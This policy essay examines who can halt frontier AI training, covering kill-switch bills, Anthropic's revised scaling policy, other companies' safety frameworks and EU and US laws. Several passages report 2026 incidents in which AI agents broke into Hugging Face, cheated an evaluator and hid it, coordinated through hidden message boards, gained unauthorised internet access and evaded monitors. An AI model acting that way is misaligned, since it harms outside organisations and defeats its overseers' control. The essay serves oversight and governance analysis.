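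Disclosure is the mildest option. The FRONTIER Act, a bill outlined in *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), would require risk-management frameworks, continuing assessments and reports of serious incidents, depending on the developer's size. Verification goes further. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a regulator has options between trusting a company and banning its work. But hard stops need verification just as much, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing what a company is training.

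Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious kind of verification. With the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, an evaluator could see test results as they arrived, question the engineers who ran the tests and notice what a summary left out. This access would close much of the information gap that the case for company control depends on. It would also go beyond the Accord's audits, which assess whether a company's controls work as intended.

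These evaluators can warn the company, and the public if they have the right to publish, but they cannot stop a run. A warning may not delay the company for long. OpenAI did not wait for METR and Redwood Research to verify its fixes before it resumed training. An evaluator invited by the company may also hesitate to publish something that would end its access. A legal right of access would help with this, but somebody would still need the authority to act on a warning.

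### Who decides, what is shut off and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) question supporters of AI "kill switches" about giving somebody that authority. They cite a poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused. Lawmakers have responded with proposals for shutdown powers, but Klaassen and Frazier write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the power, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

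Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would give the order, and a company that disobeyed an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. A single official can act quickly, but the secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. Slaughter and May describe concern that a few individuals already dominate federal decisions on AI. When Amazon raised concerns about Mythos, its point of contact was reportedly the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. An independent board would be better protected from pressure but probably slower.

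Deciding what an order should shut off is harder, because a frontier model is rarely in only one place. Copies may be serving hospitals and banks while others write code inside the company, and a successor may already be in training. The bill would require companies to be able to restrict access to a model, slow it down, suspend it or shut it down. An order that only cut off customers would not stop agents inside the company, like those that attacked Hugging Face. An order can also affect more people than intended. In June, government restrictions aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

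Deciding when a stop is justified is the hardest of the three. Supporters of the bill describe it as a response to an imminent or catastrophic risk, but an official still has to decide how likely the catastrophe must be and how strong the evidence must be. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised an analysis of the June order by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who observed that the government had used a kill switch without a doctrine for when its use is justified. There was also no independent technical standard for resolving the factual dispute between the government and Anthropic.

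Court review would help, since a judge could check whether the official had the legal power to issue the order, named a specific activity and had enough evidence. But if an appeal suspends the order, the company may finish its training run before the court rules, and if the order stays in force, a mistake could delay the company for months. A two-month appeal would outlast the typical gap between frontier releases. An order could instead expire after, say, 14 days unless the official persuaded a judge to extend it. This would limit the damage from a bad order, but only if the court had technical advisers ready to help it decide in that time.

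### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which are requirements fixed in advance, from standards, which somebody must interpret case by case. American aviation law has both a rule that pilots may not fly within eight hours of drinking and a standard that they may not fly while under the influence of alcohol. The rule is easy to check but grounds some pilots who are fit to fly. The standard is closer to the main concern, whether the pilot is impaired, but somebody has to judge that.

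For AI, a rule might forbid any training run above a stated amount of computing power without a licence. A standard might forbid any run that poses an unreasonable risk to the public. Under the rule, a company knows whether it needs a licence before it buys chips, and a regulator can enforce the limit without understanding the model. But the rule will also stop some safe runs and miss some dangerous ones. Whoever applies the standard can take account of new evidence and good safeguards, but the outcome depends on their skill and nerve.

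To compare these errors, suppose companies plan 20 large runs in a year, 18 safe and 2 dangerous. A rule based on computing power stops 11 of the safe runs and 1 of the dangerous ones. Under a standard, a capable official has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous run and a 10 per cent chance of stopping each safe one. An official under political pressure is half as likely to stop either kind of run.

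| | Dangerous runs missed, on average | Safe runs stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Standard, capable official | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Standard, official under pressure | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The capable official does better than the rule on both counts. The official under pressure stops far fewer safe runs than the rule does but misses more dangerous ones. Let c be the cost of stopping a safe run and h the cost of missing a dangerous one. The rule is then better than the official under pressure if:

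11c + h < 0.9c + 1.2h

This simplifies to h > 50.5c. So the rule is worth its many false alarms only if a missed danger does more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless stop. Somebody worried about losing a season of products would probably choose the standard even with a weak official, while somebody worried about an irreversible catastrophe would choose the rule. A more accurate trigger or a more timid official would lower the required ratio.

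Supporters of hard stops think an official with discretion to halt training would realistically face pressure not to. The company under review would have more data, more lawyers and perhaps commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the official would answer to a government that may have promised to win an AI race. Like a company, a government can commit itself in advance, for example through a statute with a fixed trigger. It could later repeal the statute, but a repeal is public and needs a vote, whereas an official who decides against issuing an order may leave no record.

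The choice also affects what happens while the evidence is unclear. If an official had needed proof of danger before halting OpenAI's Astra project, the work could have continued during the weeks when the company was unsure of the model's capabilities, but it would have waited if the company had needed to show that the model was below the threshold. A standard can put the burden of proof on the company, which would answer much of this objection. But many people prefer narrow orders because they want the government to justify each interruption, so they are unlikely to accept this change.

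Amodei's proposal combines the two approaches: a rule sets the minimum waiting period, and the authority uses its judgement to decide whether to extend it. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that he favours voluntary review and doubts that anyone can simply pause AI development. But he said recursive self-improvement may need a different approach: "let's not build it until we know it's safe." Someone would still have to decide what counts as knowing that, and the two sides disagree about whether to leave the decision to the company, an official or a test that lawmakers wrote beforehand.

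## Do companies stop their own training when stopping is costly?

The best-known promise by an AI company to stop its own work is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out when the company would pause training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says the policy was the first safety framework of its kind and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times as its models have become more capable, so its history shows what can happen to a promise to pause as the time to keep it approaches.

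### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to protecting a model better against misuse and theft if it reached a certain capability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels largely undefined. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes an Anthropic researcher's reading of the central passage, which is that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

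The promise always had an exception, and Anthropic widened it before dropping the promise altogether.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause | What would excuse it from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When it could not provide the safeguards a model required | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When it could not provide the safeguards a model required | A rival reaching, or about to reach, the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards |
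| 3.0, February 2026 | No fixed condition | No excuse needed |

A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy contained an exception that could release the company from its promise if even one competitor was careless. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have had to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

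Anthropic also made smaller changes, which it lists in a public log. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement at about the time the requirement began to cause it difficulty. Neither change proves bad faith, and longer intervals may well produce better tests.

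Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group is mainly the ASL-3 protections it already had. The second consists of stronger measures, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, which Anthropic will adopt only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead.

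To make up for the missing pause, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports, which also cover some models in internal use, and a roadmap of safety work. It called the roadmap's contents "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards". In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", a freedom every company has without a policy.

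Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also left the matter open, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than about safety. Third, no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had called the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

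Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had a motive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because the opposite finding could oblige it to introduce very expensive safeguards or even to pause.

That February, Anthropic judged whether its own model had crossed a safety threshold and then raised the threshold. On the 10th, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, under which AI would have to double the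 pace of AI progress. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public received some of the analysis anyway.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied to critics that the policy had always been open to revision. He thought it natural for the first attempt at a new kind of risk management to change a great deal. A company that binds itself before it understands the risks may also turn out to have promised the wrong thing. If Anthropic had paused alone, for example, it might have handed the lead to less careful developers and lost its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky acknowledged that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

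His critics accept that the text allowed revisions, but they complain that Anthropic's staff encouraged people to treat the promise as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. When someone objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person could not have read the policy. According to thezvi, people relied on such assurances when they decided how far to support the company.

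But Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company responsible for breaking its commitment. Thezvi likewise preferred an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release. The two sides therefore disagree more about what Anthropic owed the people who believed it than about whether it should have kept the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody will follow. But they note that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect. They also argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should, by its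 own logic, campaign harder for regulation. By November Amodei was asking for a law that would let the authorities block training.

Anthropic's explanation supports external limits more strongly than anything its critics said. A company that had promised to pause, and had employed people to make that promise work, concluded that it could not sensibly bear the burden of pausing alone. The explanation does not show that a law would set better thresholds, since officials would have to use the same inconclusive tests.

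### What the other companies promised

Anthropic's old policy was still the highest-scoring of the twelve companies' frameworks assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured the frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100 per cent. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more checked the results for consistency. The team worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and disclosed that SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework.

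Anthropic scored 34 per cent for version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest score, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more by using provisions that others had already written.

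One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of putting development on hold if it could not achieve the necessary safeguards. Nobody scored above 50 per cent. The four companies that reached it had made these promises:

| Company | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
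| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording on models already released |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Only a possibility, and only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

The other eight scored 25 per cent or less. These scores are compatible with *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which found conditions for halting development in eight of the same twelve companies' frameworks. *Common Elements* recorded only whether a condition existed, whereas Stelling and colleagues also looked at how firmly the company had committed itself. A company that "may consider" a pause has described a condition without promising to act when it arises.

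Most of the frameworks leave the final decision to senior executives. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90 per cent as an advisory committee, but the company's leaders may decide without it. Banks and nuclear operators try to separate the people who assess a risk from those who profit by taking it. Among the twelve AI companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven frameworks did not mention internal audit of AI risks.

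Under several safety frameworks, companies also measure their risk against that of their competitors. Suppose company A releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Company B concludes that its own model would add little danger and relaxes its safeguards. Company C compares itself with both and does the same. Each company can defend its decision, but the total danger rises, and none of them has asked whether that total is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear this kind of collective decline. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

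Google DeepMind added such a clause in the third version of its framework. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. xAI's draft framework had set specific limits on cyber capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those limits, and the final framework in August omitted them. Neither company clearly justified its changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length.

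Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's framework is a poor guide to its conduct, because it may act carefully under a vague framework or ignore a strict one.

### The incidents of summer 2026

A company cannot stop a dangerous run until somebody there understands that it is dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI took about two months to recognise such a danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise an account of the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, communicated between runs that the company meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps.

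Nobody at the company knew of a reason to stop between the first signs in May and the audit in July, so its willingness to stop made no difference.

The incident also showed how hard it is to know when work can safely resume. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and erased the message board they had used to communicate. The agents created another within days of the tests restarting. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

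Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing the result, but it searched only after a competitor had reported trouble, which suggests that its routine monitoring had missed some of these cases.

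OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times. That figure comes from a wider review that was still going on in October, so it may rise.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

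OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and look for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* records. Four days later, it concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. The restart did not necessarily break OpenAI's framework, which allows development at that level if OpenAI itself decides that the safeguards are good enough.

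OpenAI later presented the August pause as proof that it honours its commitment to slow down or stop when continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The pause gives that claim some support. The company interrupted valuable work when, as far as anyone has reported, the law did not require it to, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes it as saying that it "incurred great cost". But smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

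OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. This time the company stopped both RL training and internal use of its frontier models, so the pause affected more of its daily work.

This incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India reported at the time. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a typo for 20. If NDTV's date were right, OpenAI would have let its most capable models run for 18 days after one of them had reached the internet.

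Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI said its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, but they did not certify that training was safe to resume. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training, about three weeks after the event.

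Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on. Shelving the release did not by itself stop any training, but it may have been expensive because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model.

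Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. It had also halted cybersecurity tests run with outside partners.

| What stopped | What set off the pause | Who decided | How long it lasted | Who set the condition for resuming | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training on models intended for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | OpenAI | Two weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI; no outside check known |
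| OpenAI's largest planned RL run (August) | The same events | OpenAI | Until 28 August | OpenAI | OpenAI; no outside check known |
| OpenAI's frontier RL training and internal use (September) | A model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI, using its own AI agents |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI | No new date known | OpenAI | No outside check known |
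| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments (summer) | Came after Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems | Anthropic | Several weeks | Anthropic | No outside check known |

The table supports the case for company control in one respect. Both companies acted without an order, and OpenAI's second pause came within a day or so of the incident, faster than most public authorities could have acted. But each company also decided when its own work was safe enough to continue, even though it had a financial interest in the answer. Deciding when to continue is less urgent than deciding to stop, so the need for speed is no reason to leave that decision to the company. An outside evaluator could have spent a few days checking OpenAI's repairs while the models were idle.

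Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to show that its power to stop has been used, or tested under independent observation. They would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer. OpenAI can now point to real stops, but Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of stops a weaker measure of control than the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published that second number.

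### What boards can do

A company's board of directors can overrule its chief executive without a regulator's help. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports from management and review its decisions. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are strong on paper, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having a board committee that oversees risk. Only Naver scored as high, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less.

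A committee can review decisions most effectively if it hears of them in time. A board committee is unlikely to meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, but it could more easily decide whether a paused run should restart. The Tribune and NDTV attribute the September pause to OpenAI without mentioning the committee.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the decision last once the staff and the main investor could take the work elsewhere.

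The dismissal was not an attempt to stop a training run, so it is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board ordered a halt. Employees might support a halt they believed was necessary, and many signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026. But a long halt would reduce the value of their shares and might lead some employees to leave for competitors. A board that expected a revolt could decide not to order a halt, and outsiders would never learn that it had considered one.

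Anthropic has tried to strengthen its board with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic consulted the Trust about changes to the policy and sent it reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. Version 3.0 added a requirement that both the board and the Trust approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risk with that of its competitors. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

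The approval requirement is the closest either company comes to an internal veto. It covers the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use, and it gives a say to people who do not profit from the result. But Thezvi doubts the Trust would resist management, given the Trust's membership and the company's past conduct. The Trust's new powers also come from a policy Anthropic has already revised three times since February.

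### How much the pauses cost

The pauses of 2026 were short compared with the median of 49 days between a leading company's frontier releases. OpenAI's two-week pause lasted less than a third of that interval, and its September pause less than a quarter. OpenAI continued to serve its customers throughout August. It has not published a figure for the "great cost" it says it bore, so outsiders cannot compare that cost with what it stood to lose from another attack.

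A little algebra shows how far such pauses can be taken as evidence. Let c be what each day of a pause costs a company, and let B be what its leaders think the company gains by fixing the problem first, for instance by avoiding lawsuits and further intrusions. If they care only about the company's interests, they will pause for d days when:

B > c × d

A two-week pause shows that B was greater than 14c. A six-month pause would require B to be greater than about 180c, nearly 13 times as much. The daily cost probably also rises as a pause goes on, which would make the difference larger. A company can make up for two lost weeks, but after several months its customers and researchers may have moved to a rival. So a company that readily pauses for two weeks may still refuse to pause for six months, even if its values and honesty have not changed.

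The most demanding case so far is Anthropic's later decision, reported by Mynavi News, to delay a pretraining run by at least six weeks. That is almost as long as the typical gap between releases. However, pretraining is an early stage, and a company can keep improving its existing models while it waits, so the delay may not have postponed Anthropic's next release by the full six weeks. Anthropic was also asking for legislation at the time and may have wanted to show it was serious.

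OpenAI paused after incidents that would have damaged its reputation if it had carried on. A harder test would be alarming evidence that only the company knew about. The early results on Astra came close, but OpenAI received them while it was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can tell which led it to stop. Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 in February was a quieter case because no outsider had been harmed, and the company decided that the model was below the threshold and continued.

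Outsiders also cannot see how often managers consider a pause and reject it. Five pauses would be reassuring if there had been six serious warnings but alarming if there had been fifty, and the published evidence is consistent with both. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and whether the challenge changed anything, and publish a summary. This would not delay any training. If the summaries covered decisions to continue as well as to stop, outsiders could begin to estimate how often companies heed their own warnings.

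The events of 2026 show that AI companies sometimes stop their own training. They don't show whether a company would stop if it expected to fall behind permanently, because no pause has yet lasted long enough for a company to lose its lead. Anthropic had once promised to accept that risk, but it withdrew the promise before having to act on it.

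## What laws in force and pending bills could stop

A law could hold a company to the kind of promise that Anthropic withdrew, but only if someone can enforce it while a model is still in training. The main frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not expressly give anyone the power to halt a training run. Some bills and drafts in the US Congress would create such a power, although the best known, the AI Kill Switch Act, probably would not.

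| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Who could order a stop | Stage reached | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice at 10²⁵ FLOP; orders after a breach or a serious risk | European Commission | Release, and probably some internal use | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None for a stop | Nobody | Reports on release and internal use | $1 million per violation |
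| California's SB 813 | Signed in 2026 | None for a stop | Nobody | Voluntary or required checks by outside verifiers | None for training a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | None for a stop | Nobody | Registration, then reports on release and internal use | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of homeland security | Models already earning money from outside users | $20 million a day |
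| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of commerce | Development, including training | Civil or criminal penalties |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Serious and immediate danger, or failure to meet federal standards | Secretary of commerce | Internal use and release, with possible limits on development | Civil penalties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal, due to return in January 2027 | The law's own entry into force | Congress, then a new federal agency | All advanced development | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
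| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | A company's failure to contain a dangerous system | State officials | Dangerous models, and AI that designs AI | None set |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), or of learning that it will do so. The Commission can therefore learn of a large run before it begins, but the company does not have to wait for a reply, so this is much weaker than a licensing requirement.

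Companies whose models exceed this level have further duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. An order to reduce a risk might conceivably include pausing a run, but the Act does not mention pauses, and a company training its model in Texas would certainly contest such an order. The threat of losing European customers gives the Commission more leverage, because a company that expected its model to be kept off the market might decide the run was not worth finishing.

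It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that it probably covers most internal use. The article on the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. But an explanatory passage treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the definition of "putting into service" includes the developer's own use. A model with tools and access to company networks would fit this description. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development would not qualify.

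On this reading, the Act would cover an AI agent writing code for OpenAI's staff in Dublin, but it would not clearly cover a base model halfway through pretraining, which is not yet in service anywhere. Developers can also sign a code of practice to show compliance. The code lets them define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so a company could classify its research systems as low-risk and protect them less.

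### The American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its core requirement, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, is that each large developer publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act is very similar but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, and neither law requires developers to get permission to train a model.

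SB 53 gives some legal force to a company's own promises, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. If a company promises to halt development at a certain threshold and then continues, it could owe up to $1 million. But it can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not need California's consent to do so.

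SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed this year, sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess the safety of AI models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The laws should make outside checks more trustworthy, but an auditor who finds a dangerous training run can't stop it without persuading someone else to act.

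Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. The legislature passed it shortly before two members of Congress published a federal draft in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In September, the Illinois bill's author, Daniel Didech, joined the legislators behind the California and New York laws in asking AI companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. They would have had less reason to ask for a voluntary pact if their laws had let officials slow the companies down.

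California came closer to regulating training in 2024. SB 1047, by the same state senator who later wrote SB 53, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training and any copies of the model under its control. In most cases, the company would have decided when to use it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later he was promoting proposals that would let state officials order a shutdown.

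### How models in internal use escape the rules

Kwon and Casper attribute the weakness of these laws to their origin in product regulation. A maker of toys or medical devices develops a product, has it checked and then sells it, so a regulator can intervene before the sale. A frontier model may do important work inside the company for months before it goes on sale, and some models may never be sold. During internal use, a model may also have access to private code, the ability to launch new training runs, and weaker safeguards than customers would get.

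Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and must send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter. But neither law defines "extensively". A company could let ten researchers try a model, then a hundred, then connect it to its main code base, without reaching an obvious point at which the review duty begins.

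The timing of the reports is also a problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with new training, tools and tasks. By March it may be far more capable. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it can honestly call each one minor. The next quarterly summary will describe the result, but the company need not include the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summary.

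Regulators may not know which companies to ask for information. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It would also bar a company from deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful system internally for years in breach of its duty to cooperate, and the government might learn of it only from an employee. The RAISE Act partly solves this by making large developers register before they develop a frontier model in New York. The register will identify the companies but not the models they are running.

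The Hugging Face attack largely supports this analysis, which Kwon and Casper published in January. A law that relied on incident reports would have done only a little better than one that applied only once a model was released, because a company cannot report an incident it has not yet understood. Kwon and Casper's claim that internal use produces no outside signals is slightly too strong, since an agent that breaks into another company leaves traces that the victim can report. But those reports come too late to prevent the first attack.

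### When a fine is only a price

A company might still abandon a training run for fear of a fine. The EU's maximum fine is by far the highest in the three jurisdictions. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the 3 per cent ceiling would be about $12 billion, or 11 days' sales. California's maximum is $1 million, or less than 90 seconds of Alphabet's sales.

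Whether the maximum fine is enough to deter a breach depends on how often the Commission catches one. For a lead worth $10 billion, the maximum is just high enough if the Commission catches nine breaches in ten, but less than a quarter of what is needed if it catches one in five. Both comparisons assume the Commission always imposes the maximum, which regulators seldom do.

The ceiling also depends on a company's sales, which can be a poor guide to what it hopes to gain. A start-up that has sold almost nothing would face a maximum fine of €15 million, however highly investors value its research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the value of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with little more than a page of text on its website, at $32 billion. A €15 million fine would be about 0.05% of that.

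Fixed daily fines deter larger companies less. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill would cover, would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. Alphabet would owe $7.3 billion after a year, less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue.

If a company can pay a fine and keep the model, the fine is just a cost of doing business. A fine becomes a hard stop when it keeps growing until it exceeds anything the company could gain from the model, or when the order remains in force after payment and the authority has another way to enforce it. The EU can give its fines some backing at release by keeping a finished model off its market. The fines have much less backing during training, because the Commission has no clear power to halt the run, and a company that has filed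 its notices and reduced the risks to the Commission's satisfaction has broken no rule.

### What federal officials could already do

President Trump said in September that the government already has adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Some of these powers could disrupt a training run, but Congress designed none of them to halt a run on the grounds that the model might be dangerous.

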